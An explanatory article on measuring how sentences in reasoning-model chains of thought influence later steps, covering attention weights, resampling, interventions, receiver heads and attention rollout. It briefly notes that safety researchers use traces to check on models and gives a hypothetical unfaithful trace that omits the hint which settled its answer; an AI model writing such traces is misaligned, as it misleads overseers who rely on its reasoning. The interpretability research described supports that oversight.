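# Attention and Causal Influence between Steps in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, and How Far Attribution Methods Must Agree

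## Reasoning traces, attention and causal effect

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The text between the question and the final answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. On a hard mathematics problem, a trace can run past a hundred sentences and include plans, arithmetic, doubts and repeated calculations. An attribution is a score for how much one step contributed to a later step or to the answer. Some attribution methods use the model's attention, some regenerate the rest of the trace many times, and others block or delete a step and measure what changes.

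Safety researchers and others already use reasoning traces to check on models, but a trace doesn't show which of its sentences affected the answer. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple describe the reasons why writing out steps helps so much as still largely unclear, and they study this by measuring how much each part of a trace raises the chance of a correct completion. If two methods pick out different sentences in the same trace, a reader needs to know whether one method is wrong or the two measure different things.

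### How a model writes a trace

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to 1. A sampling routine then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the routine draws a token that marks the end. Generating a trace of 4,000 tokens takes 4,000 runs.

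The separation between reasoning and answering comes from training, not from this loop. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Qwen3 models learn to put their trace between an opening and a closing marker, and that the training reward combines adherence to this format with the correctness of the final response. On that description, the reward does not score the steps themselves, so a sentence that contributes nothing to the answer is not penalized as long as the answer is correct.

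Because of the random draw, the same question yields different traces on different runs. Bogdan and Macar, whose experiments supply much of the evidence on this subject, point out that a partial trace, cut off after some sentence, fixes a probability distribution over everything that could come next. The trace on the page is a single sample from that distribution. To learn how a sentence changes the distribution, one has to sample many times.

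Researchers often trace influence through a neural network with gradients, which measure how a tiny change in one number alters another. But gradients can't pass through the sampling of a token, because the sampler picks one token or another, with nothing in between. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) lists randomness, discreteness and the lack of gradients among the reasons reasoning models are hard to interpret.

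### How a later token reads an earlier one

During a single run, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer processes each position separately. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions.

At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, using a formula that compares the vectors at the two positions. The weights are never negative and they sum to 1. The head then takes a vector from each of those positions, averages the vectors according to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the vector at the current position. For example, if a head working at the word "bits" puts a weight of 0.3 on an earlier "20", the vector from "20" counts for 30 percent of the average. Because heads give no weight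 to later positions, a reasoning step can draw on earlier steps but not on later ones.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model used for much of the evidence on this subject, has 48 layers of 40 attention heads, or 1,920 heads in all. Each head has its own attention weights at every position, so a weight of 0.3 in one head describes only one of 1,920 channels.

### Why sentences, and what they hide

Tokens are an awkward unit for explaining a trace. A trace of 4,200 tokens contains nearly nine million pairs of an earlier and a later token for each head, while the same trace cut into 144 sentences contains about ten thousand pairs. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue for using sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine separate reasoning steps. A sentence also often states a single proposition, which makes it a plausible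 step in an argument.

A sentence often, but not always, corresponds to a single reasoning step. One trace in that paper works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its second sentence, "Hmm, let's see", asserts nothing. A later sentence ends in a colon, and the expression it introduces counts as a separate sentence. Another calculates both 16³ and 16⁴. Sentence 12 (counting from zero) expresses doubt about the answer so far and proposes checking it by converting the number, so its single score covers both the doubt and the plan.

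Sentences are roughly 29 tokens long, so averaging over a sentence can also hide the effect of one decisive token. *Global CoT Analysis* points to token-level work that looks for places where a model's probability splits between qualitatively different futures, and such a split can fall mid-sentence. Macar and colleagues still list "unit of analysis" as a difficulty, with a question mark after it. The sentence is a reasonable starting point, and nobody claims much more for it.

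### Did the earlier step cause the later one?

In the base-16 trace, the model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits. It then converts the number to decimal, gets 419,430, and works out that the number needs 19 bits. This is correct, because the leading digit, 6, needs only three bits (110). In sentence 42, the model goes back to the earlier figure of 20.

Suppose that an attention head at sentence 42 puts most of its weight on sentence 11, which concluded that the number would be 20 bits. Sentence 11 may have caused sentence 42, but the weight shows only where the head took information from. That information might have made no difference, because the vector the head picked up was small or because later layers did not use it. Sentence 8 also contains the figure 20, so the same information was available there.

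To find out whether a reasoning step affects what the model does, a researcher has to intervene, which means deliberately changing one thing while leaving the rest of the set-up alone. The researcher can replace a sentence, delete it, or prevent later tokens from attending to it. The effect of the step is the difference between what the model does with the intervention and what it does without it.

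That still leaves two quantities which are easy to run together. Take a chain of three steps in which A leads to B and B leads to C. Let A be the plan to convert the number to decimal, B the result 419,430, and C the conclusion that the number has 19 bits. Suppose also that C depends on A only by way of B. The total effect of A on C is the effect when everything after A is free to change:

total effect = P(C given A) − P(C given a different step in place of A)

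With invented numbers, say that the model reaches C in 90 percent of its continuations when the plan is there, and in 40 percent when some other step stands in its place and the model writes the rest afresh. The total effect is 0.5. That is a large effect. The direct effect is the effect when the steps in between stay as they were:

direct effect = P(C given A and B) − P(C given a different step, and B)

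The text now contains 419,430 both with and without the plan. The model can get to 19 bits from that number alone, so it reaches C in 90 percent of cases either way. A therefore has no direct effect on C, although its total effect is large.

Someone who looked only at attention might well miss A. The number used in C is in B, so the heads at C are likely to attend to B and unlikely to attend to A. One method could also rank A first and another rank it last without contradiction, if the first measured total effects and the second measured direct effects. Low agreement between two methods is therefore not by itself evidence against either.

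Keeping B fixed usually means keeping its words the same. If an intervention stops every later token from attending to A, the tokens of B can't attend to A either, so the model's internal vectors at B can change even though B's text doesn't. This kind of intervention therefore approximates the direct effect but doesn't fully isolate it.

Interventions can also miss a step's influence. An outcome is overdetermined if another step or the context is also enough to produce it, and removing one step may then have no effect even if that step was enough by itself.

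### Two words with two meanings

A rollout is one continuation of a partial trace that the model samples until it reaches a final answer. A hundred rollouts from sentence 13 means the model finished the problem a hundred times from that point. Attention rollout is an unrelated technique that involves no sampling and multiplies attention matrices across layers to estimate how information travels through the network.

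"Faithful" is more confusing because it can describe either an attribution or a text. A faithful attribution matches how the model's behaviour depends on its steps, so changing a sentence with a high score changes what follows. A faithful text is a trace that states the considerations that produced the answer. Either can occur without the other. If a hint in the question settles the answer and the trace never mentions the hint, the text is unfaithful. But an attribution that gave every sentence in the trace a score near zero would be faithful, since none of those sentences affected the answer.

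### Two numbers for comparing things

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Say that, with a certain sentence replaced, the model answers 19 in half of its rollouts and 20 in the other half, and that with the sentence in place it answers 19 in 90 percent and 20 in 10 percent. For each answer, take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, and then average these logarithms with the first set of probabilities as weights:

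0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions in the same example changes the result to 0.37. It is infinite if an answer appears in the first distribution but never in the second, which is a practical nuisance when the distributions are estimated from a hundred samples. Bogdan and colleagues apply the measure both to distributions over final answers and to the model's predictions for single tokens.

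Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two methods order the same sentences, by ranking the sentences on each method's scores and correlating the ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and values around 0 mean that neither ranking helps to predict the other. If one method ranks five sentences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the correlation is 0.8. The measure ignores the sizes of the scores, which is useful when one score is a share of attention and the other is a KL divergence, since these have no unit in common. However, two methods can therefore correlate perfectly even if one scores a single sentence far above the rest and the other's scores decrease gradually from sentence to sentence down the ranking.

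### Three methods on the same traces

In *Thought Anchors*, Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy applied three methods to the same set of traces. The first compares final answers across 100 rollouts with a sentence kept or replaced. The second scores sentences by the attention they receive from later sentences through certain heads. The third blocks attention to a sentence and measures how predictions for later tokens change. They call a sentence with outsized influence on the rest of a trace a thought anchor, and they take the consistency between the methods as evidence that sentence-level analysis is worth pursuing. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the traces used.

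The main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek. Bogdan and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a standard collection of mathematics questions, and chose ten difficult problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each, they generated one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces average 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. The researchers excluded the part of each trace after the point where the model gives the same answer in more than 98 percent of resamples.

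These choices are reasonable, because if the model always solved a problem, hardly any sentence could change the answer and there would be little to measure. But they limit the findings to ten problems that the model solves only some of the time. The team repeated the resampling and attention analyses on a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but not the blocking of attention.

To see what kinds of sentence matter, the team had another language model, GPT-4o, sort every sentence into one of eight categories:

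| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Reads or rephrases the problem | "I need to find the area of a circle with radius 5 cm." |
| Plan generation | States or chooses a plan | "Let me compute each term" |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact or formula without computing | "Each digit represents a power of 16." |
| Active computation | Calculates or does algebra | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
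| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, re-evaluates or backtracks | "There's a discrepancy here." |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises results | "So, 419,430 in decimal." |
| Self checking | Verifies earlier steps | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | "Therefore, the answer is…" |

Active computation is the largest category, at 32.7 percent of sentences. Another 20.1 percent retrieve facts, 15.5 percent state plans and 14.0 percent manage uncertainty. The categories also seem to correspond to something inside the model, since a simple classifier using only the activity of the model's last layer recovered them with an average F1 score of 0.71 (F1 is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1). But the categories are not sharply separated. In the base-16 trace, GPT-4o labeled sentence 12, which expresses doubt about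 the answer and proposes a conversion, as uncertainty management, and sentence 13, which proposes much the same conversion, as plan generation.

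## What an attention weight does and does not measure

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can record all its attention weights in a single pass over a finished trace, without resampling or deletion. Attention therefore takes far less compute than any other source of attributions. But a lot of further computation can take place between a head's weight on a position and the words the model writes next.

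### The weight and the vector it multiplies

A head working at position i starts from the vectors x₁ to xᵢ that the previous layer left at each position. It computes a query vector from xᵢ and a key vector from every xⱼ. The weight on position j depends on how well the two match:

αᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (queryᵢ · keyⱼ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key vector. A different set of learned numbers, the matrices W_V and W_O and the constant vector b_V, determines what the head takes from position j. They turn xⱼ into a transformed vector:

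f(xⱼ) = (xⱼ W_V + b_V) W_O

The head's output is the weighted sum of these transformed vectors:

yᵢ = αᵢ₁ f(x₁) + αᵢ₂ f(x₂) + … + αᵢᵢ f(xᵢ)

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) wrote the output in this form to show that the size of position j's contribution, αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), depends on the norm (length) of f(xⱼ) as much as on the weight αᵢⱼ.

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on position A and 0.1 on position B, and the transformed vectors have norms of 0.1 and 2.0. The contributions have sizes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.20, so B contributes more than twice as much as A despite having a ninth of its weight. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore propose using the norm of the product, rather than the weight, to measure how much each position contributes to a head's output.

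The correction matters more for some tokens than for others. It was measured on 992 Wikipedia passages in BERT-base, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads that fills in missing words and doesn't generate text. Within a head, the norms typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times their average, which would seldom reverse the order of two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. For ordinary tokens, the rank correlation between weight and norm was −0.06, so the correction changes the ranking by weight somewhat but doesn't consistently favor tokens with high or low weights. The exceptions were common words, which had systematically shorter transformed vectors, and a few special tokens.

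### Attention sinks

An attention head's softmax weights sum to 1, so the head assigns weight to some positions even when none of them holds useful information. Positions that receive large weights this way but contribute little are called attention sinks.

In BERT, the clearest case is the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that many heads put very large weights on it, and that changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions. They guessed that the heads were in effect doing nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's weighted vectors were generally small. Where the weight was high, the vector before weighting tended to be short (a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and norm), so the two largely cancelled. The pattern was weaker for commas and full stops, at −0.25.

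In models that generate text, the first token of the input is often the sink, because every later position can attend to it. Punctuation could also distort attention scores in a reasoning trace, because a score that averages attention over a sentence's tokens includes the full stop along with the numbers. Very short sentences would be affected most. The BERT results are a reason to check for this in a reasoning model, but they don't establish that it happens there.

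### What a position holds, and what later layers do with it

An attention weight shows which position a head read from, but not where the information there originated. In the first layer, the vector at a position describes little more than the token there. By the twentieth layer, earlier heads have added information from many other positions. A head that attends to the "20" in sentence 11 of the base-16 trace may therefore be reading information that an earlier layer copied there from sentence 8 or from the question.

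The outputs of different heads can also cancel if they point in opposite directions, because the model adds together the outputs of all the heads in a layer. For example, one head might attend to a sentence and raise the logit for "19" by 2.0, while another attends to the same sentence and lowers it by 1.8. Both heads would have large weights on the sentence and make large contributions by the norm measure, but together they would raise the logit by only 0.2.

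Compensation is a different problem, because it affects interventions as well as attention. When a researcher removes one component, a later one may do its job. *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Kevin Wang and colleagues, describes both cancellation and compensation in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody. Some of the heads that attended to "Mary" made that name more likely, and others made it less likely. When the researchers disabled the heads that made it more likely, other heads that had done little took over part of their work.

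So a component can contribute to the intact model's output even if removing it changes little. In that case the attention weight isn't misleading about what the head read, but it is a poor guide to what would happen without the head. Removing the head shows what would happen without it, but shows little about what it read. This is the same overdetermination that occurs among the sentences of a trace, here among the model's components.

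### Attention rollout and attention flow

Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema partly addressed one of these gaps in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) by proposing attention rollout and attention flow, two methods for tracing information back through the layers to the input tokens it came from.

Attention rollout starts by averaging each layer's attention weights over its heads, which gives one matrix per layer with a row for each reading position. The model also adds every head's output to the vector already present, so part of each vector passes through the layer unchanged. Rollout represents this by averaging each attention matrix with the identity matrix, half and half, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) sets out:

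Â = 0.5 × (attention matrix) + 0.5 × (identity matrix)

It then multiplies these matrices across the layers. Take a model with two tokens and two layers. Token 1 can attend only to itself. Token 2 has these weights:

| | Attention of token 2 to token 1 and to itself | After averaging with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Layer 2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

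Information from token 1 can move to token 2 in layer 2, or it can move in layer 1 and stay at token 2. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43. The remaining 0.57 comes from token 2 itself. Someone who looked only at the last layer would see a weight of 0.1 on token 1 and miss most of what had already moved.

Attention flow uses the same network but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the maximum flow between it and the chosen position at the top, so the narrowest pipe on a route limits the flow along that route. In the example, the direct route from token 1 carries 0.05 and the other carries 0.4, so token 1 scores 0.45. Token 2 scores 0.60. The scores need not sum to 1 because the method computes each flow separately.

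The two methods differ much more in the computation they require than in their results in this small example. According to Abnar and Zuidema, rollout takes on the order of d × n² operations and flow d² × n⁴, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. For a trace of 4,200 tokens in a 48-layer model, flow would take roughly 850 million times as many operations. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a rival method for explaining model predictions, calls flow impractical for large language models.

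Both methods partly account for the mixing of information across positions. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) reports that their scores match gradient-based importance better than raw attention does. But rollout assumes that token identities combine linearly in proportion to the attention weights, and the half-and-half split is a convention rather than a measured property of the model. The calculation omits the norm of f(x), so a sink keeps its large weight. It also multiplies only zero or positive numbers, so two heads that cancel each other look like two heads that reinforce each other. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that its "influence" means what the rollout matrices encode, not how the model's vectors change from layer to layer.

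Rollout also ignores the output, so it gives the same scores whichever answer the final layer makes most likely. *AtMan* tested rollout, which was designed for classifiers, on models that generate text. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, rollout scored 23.1 for mean average precision, which here measures how well the highlighted words match the relevant ones. AtMan's method, which alters attention and records how the prediction changes, scored 73.7. On images, rollout assigned most of its attention to the last two patches, perhaps because each position cannot attend to later ones.

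A reasoning trace adds a difficulty that neither method was built to handle. Once the model has written 419,430, those tokens are input like any others, and rollout traces later information back to them and no further. It can't show that the model wrote that number because of the plan in an earlier sentence. In the previous section's terms, rollout misses any part of a total effect that passes through the model's choice of words.

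### Is attention explanation?

Several years before reasoning models appeared, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They mostly studied small text classifiers, in which a recurrent network turned each word into a vector, a single attention layer took a weighted average of those vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Papers often highlighted the heavily weighted words in the input and implied that those words were responsible for the prediction.

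In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show why a model made its prediction. They reasoned that if the weights do this, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

For the first property, they compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. On IMDB film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out scores. On a task of sorting newsgroup posts about hockey from posts about baseball, both figures were below 0.15.

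Jain and Wallace acknowledged that noise from the many irrelevant words could have lowered these numbers, but they gave two reasons to doubt that noise was the only cause. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, on every dataset but one. And when they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65. Noise alone should have lowered those figures too. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the low agreement, since the vector it produces for each word can depend on every other word in the text.

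For the second property, they shuffled the weights of a trained model 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the original that kept the prediction within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Shuffling the weights on that review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. One exception was hospital notes from patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words determined the classification and moving the attention did change the prediction.

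Also in 2019, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set individual attention weights in text classifiers to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but it seldom changed the class on its own. Changing the class took fewer removals when items were ranked by gradient than when they were ranked by weight. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, a milder claim than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

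Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They called the two required properties consistency and exclusivity, and disputed exclusivity in particular. A classifier learns its attention along with its other parameters, so weights inserted afterwards may be ones the model would never produce. Finding a second explanation also does not refute the first, unless an explanation has to be the only one. Jain and Wallace had already conceded that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the trained attention layer, and that a reader who wants only a sufficient explanation might accept one of several.

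A stricter version of the exclusivity test trains a second model to reproduce the first one's predictions with different attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used this test on classification datasets, but could not get the second model to produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The case against exclusivity therefore looks weaker outside classification, although failing to find alternative weights doesn't prove there are none.

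Much of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace meant an account of why the model gave a particular output, and they expected it to rule out rival accounts. Wiegreffe and Pinter would accept one plausible account among several. Kobayashi and colleagues, writing a year later, asked only what contributes to a head's output, which the norm measures well. But the norm doesn't explain why the model gave that output in Jain and Wallace's sense, because a large contribution to one head can still make no difference to the prediction.

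### From classifiers to long generated text

The mixing problem also affects reasoning models, and is probably worse in them. Jain and Wallace attributed it to one recurrent network that mixed information between words before a single attention layer. In a model like R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, every layer mixes information between positions again before it reaches the heads above.

The exclusivity test is poorly suited to reasoning models. In the older classifiers, a researcher could swap one set of attention weights and hold everything else constant. But changing an early head in a reasoning model alters the input to later heads, and therefore their weights too. Jain and Wallace limited their claims to tasks that output a single label or short answer, and left text generation to future work.

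Deleting a sentence from a reasoning trace also differs from deleting a word from a review, as Jain and Wallace did. A person wrote the review, so the rest of it didn't depend on the model reading that word. In a trace, most of the text after a sentence is there because the model wrote it after reading that sentence. A leave-one-out test on a finished trace holds this later text fixed, so it measures something closer to the sentence's direct effect than to its total effect. Any agreement between the test and attention is therefore also closer to agreement about the direct effect.

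Jain and Wallace call it "an admittedly subjective question" how strongly attention should correlate with other measures of importance before it counts as a reliable explanation. They used the agreement between two of those other measures as their standard. This is sensible, although two measures can agree because they share a flaw.

### Attention mass and causal tracing in latent reasoning models

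*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compares attention with interventions in latent reasoning models, which don't write their intermediate steps. Such a model feeds a vector it has just computed back in as its next input, without sampling a token. Because its "thoughts" are vectors, nobody can read one or replace it with a sentence of different meaning, so the results apply to written traces only by analogy.

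Aswal and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1.24 billion) separately on two tasks: following chains of logical relations through a graph, and grade-school arithmetic. They used two published training recipes, Coconut and CODI, and added controls. One control, pause-as-thought, replaces the vectors fed back to the model with fixed learned vectors. Another follows the Coconut recipe but disturbs the order of its training stages.

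They measured attention mass at the token just before the answer, by averaging its weights over all layers and heads and adding up the share that went to the thoughts. They also removed the thoughts altogether and recorded the accuracy. Set side by side, the two measurements often disagree:

| Model and task | Attention to thoughts | Accuracy with thoughts (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
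| GPT-2, pause-as-thought, graphs | Substantial | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT-2, Coconut, graphs | Little | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| GPT-2, Coconut, arithmetic | Substantial | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-2, disturbed Coconut, arithmetic | Substantial | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama, Coconut, arithmetic | Little | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama, CODI, arithmetic | Little | 44.6 | 23.5 |

In the first row, the model attends to thoughts it can do without. In the last two rows, the model attends little to its thoughts but loses about 21 points when they are removed. In the fourth row, the model attends to its thoughts but does better without them. Even GPT-2 models with no latent-reasoning training put significant attention on thought positions when the researchers inserted such positions into the input.

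Since a model might solve a problem another way once its thoughts are gone, Aswal and colleagues also used causal tracing, which leaves them in place. They run the model on one problem, then on a second problem with a different answer, and then on the second problem again with some vectors copied over from the first run. The score shows how far the copied vectors bring back the first run's output:

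score = 1 − KL(first run, patched run) / KL(first run, second run)

A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. For the GPT-2 Coconut model on arithmetic, copying all the thoughts cut the average divergence from 10.2 to 3.2, a score of about 0.69. On graphs, the divergence fell only from 15.3 to 14.2, a score of about 0.07. On graphs, the disturbed Coconut model attends to its thoughts much more than the ordinary one does, yet its score was about 0.02.

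This is good evidence that total attention to a step is a poor measure of how much the step matters, at least in these small models. But the test is unfavorable to attention because it measures the mass from a single position, and so misses thoughts that affect the answer through later thoughts. It also averages over every head (144 in GPT-2 small), so a few heads that attend to a thought and pass on something decisive would barely change the average. Bogdan and colleagues avoid the averaging problem in their work on written traces by selecting a small set of receiver heads before averaging.

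## Scoring sentences by the attention they receive

Bogdan and colleagues define receiver heads as those whose long-range attention concentrates on a few earlier sentences. A sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets from later sentences through these heads. The score is based on the conjecture that if a sentence influences much of what follows, later sentences probably attend to it, and certain heads may account for most of this attention. The evidence for this conjecture is mixed.

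### From token weights to sentence scores

The method starts with one head and one finished trace. The head's attention weights form a table with a row for each token that reads and a column for each token it reads from. The researchers shrink the table by averaging the weights over all pairs of tokens between two sentences. Suppose the later sentence has two tokens and the earlier one has three:

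| | Earlier token 1 | Earlier token 2 | Earlier token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later token 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Later token 2 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The six weights add up to 0.24, so the entry for this pair of sentences is 0.04. Because this is an average per token, a long sentence doesn't score higher just for being long.

In the smaller table, each column shows how much attention one sentence gets from each later sentence. The sentence's vertical-attention score for that head is the average of the column below the diagonal, leaving out pairs fewer than four sentences apart so that the score reflects distant connections. For sentence 10 in a trace numbered from 0 to 59, the score is the average attention it gets from sentences 14 to 59.

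Each head therefore produces a list with one score per sentence, so R1-Distill-Qwen-14B produces 1,920 lists for each trace. The remaining steps are to find the heads whose lists have the sharpest peaks and average those lists.

### Choosing heads by kurtosis

Bogdan and colleagues measure the sharpness of a list by its kurtosis, which is high when most of the variation comes from a few extreme values. To calculate it, take each score's deviation from the mean of the list:

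kurtosis = average of (deviation⁴) / (average of deviation²)²

Here are two invented heads reading the same ten sentences, with scores in thousandths:

| Head | Scores | Mean | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Spiked | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 55 | 10 | 8.1 |

In the flat list, the squared deviations average 2 and the fourth powers average 6.8, so the kurtosis is 6.8/2² = 1.7. In the spiked list, the averages are 225 and 410,625, so the kurtosis is 8.1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Both heads give the ten sentences the same total attention, but only the second gives one sentence much more than the others.

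The researchers calculate each head's kurtosis on every trace, average it over the traces, and rank the heads by this average. One receiver head they find is head 6 in layer 36, whose scores have a few prominent spikes.

Kurtosis does not measure the size of a spike. Nine scores of 5 and one of 6 also have a kurtosis of 8.1, so a head can rank high while giving very little long-range attention to any sentence. Kurtosis also depends on the length of the list. Its maximum is about 8 for ten sentences and about 142 for 144 sentences, so a longer trace, or one divided into shorter sentences, allows higher values.

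There is also no natural cutoff between receiver heads and other heads. Bogdan and colleagues used the top 16 heads to compare types of sentence, the top 32 in their case study, and the top 64 to compare the score with other methods. For the smaller R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they used 64 heads to compare types of sentence because this made the differences more pronounced. Choosing the number for that reason makes the differences look larger than a number fixed in advance might have.

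### Which heads and which sentences stand out

If kurtosis measures something stable about a head, a head that ranks high on some problems should rank high on others. Bogdan and colleagues split their problems in half, calculated each head's kurtosis on each half, and found a correlation of 0.67. This is reasonably good evidence that the same heads tend to act as receiver heads across problems, although it comes from only ten problems.

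The receiver heads also tend to attend to the same sentences. The average correlation in sentence scores between pairs of the 16 highest-ranked heads was 0.60. But it was 0.45 for randomly selected heads, so most of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. Many heads give more attention to the same sentences, possibly because of the sentences' content or simply their position.

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues partly deal with this in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026). For each trace, they average the sentence scores over all heads and subtract this average from each head's scores before calculating kurtosis. A head then ranks high only if its attention has peaks that the average head's lacks. But they subtract the average only to choose the heads, so the final sentence scores still include whatever all the heads have in common.

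Planning, uncertainty management and self-checking sentences get the most attention through receiver heads, and active computation sentences get little. The differences look smaller in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but each of those three types still scored significantly higher than both fact retrieval and active computation. The pattern holds in two models, although both worked on the same ten problems.

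In the base-16 trace, the high-scoring sentences tend to start a calculation or state a conclusion. Bogdan and colleagues used them to divide the trace into chunks. Sentences 13 to 19 set up the conversion to decimal, 20 to 33 carry it out, 34 to 41 work out the number of bits, and 42 to 45 note the conflict with the earlier answer of 20. Sentences 46 to 62 then check both calculations. The division makes sense, but a reader could draw much the same boundaries from the words alone. Sentence 34, for example, begins "Now, to find out how many bits this number requires", which fairly clearly signals a new stage. The case study is therefore useful for illustrating what the scores pick out, but it only weakly tests whether those sentences had more influence than others.

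### Position in the trace

A sentence's score also depends on its position in the trace, and Bogdan and colleagues describe two opposing effects.

The first is dilution. A head's weights at each token sum to 1, so as the trace gets longer, more earlier sentences share the same total. In a trace of 120 equally long sentences, a head that spreads its weight evenly over everything written so far gives each earlier sentence about 4 percent of its attention at sentence 24, but less than 1 percent at sentence 119. If a sentence's score is the average attention it receives from all sentences at least four places later, sentence 20 scores about 1.7 percent and sentence 100 about 0.9 percent, even though the head treats all sentences alike. Much the same happens in a head that attends only to a few prominent sentences, because the number of prominent sentences grows with the trace.

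Proximity favors late sentences instead. Tokens tend to attend more to recent text, and every sentence that follows a late sentence is close to it. In the same trace, sentence 100 is at most 19 sentences away from any later sentence, but sentence 20 can be as many as 99 away. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) cites substantial research showing that attention favors both very early and very recent tokens, so a sentence can score higher because it is near either end of a text.

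Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why dilution and proximity should cancel out. Their only correction was to leave out the nearest sentences, which removes the strongest part of the proximity effect but does not correct for dilution. They considered weighting the attention by position but decided against it because they found no sign in exploratory analyses that position invalidated their findings. They give no figures from those analyses and list position among the paper's limitations.

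This matters when comparing sentence types, because some types usually come early and others late. Self-checking sentences mostly come in the second half of a trace. Dilution would lower their scores and proximity would raise them, so without knowing which effect is larger, it is hard to say how much of their high average comes from what they do. Comparing each sentence only with others at a similar position would help settle this.

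### Comparison with models not trained to reason

If training a model to reason creates or sharpens receiver heads, the pattern should be weaker in a base model, the general language model that developers later train to produce reasoning traces. Bogdan and colleagues gave the base version of Qwen-14B traces written by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, selected the top 16 heads in each model, and ranked the sentences by score. The reasoning model gave the highest-ranked sentences 1.8 times as much attention as the base model did, and gave the low-ranked ones less. The same comparison for R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed no difference, and the researchers describe their conclusion as "somewhat tenuous".

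Even the Qwen result has more than one explanation. The base model's attention might be more diffuse because it was reading text that another model had written, while the reasoning model was reading its own kind of text.

Hartman and colleagues provide a further reason for doubt. They had a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and an ordinary small model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the same 128 traces, and scored the sentences separately with each model's own receiver heads. They then trained the small model on the reasoning model's traces and repeated the comparison:

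| | Rank correlation, MATH | Rank correlation, MMLU | Top-five overlap, MATH | Top-five overlap, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the traces | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| After training on the traces | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects. The overlap is the number of sentences in both models' top fives divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 0.33 means the models typically share two or three of their five highest-scoring sentences.

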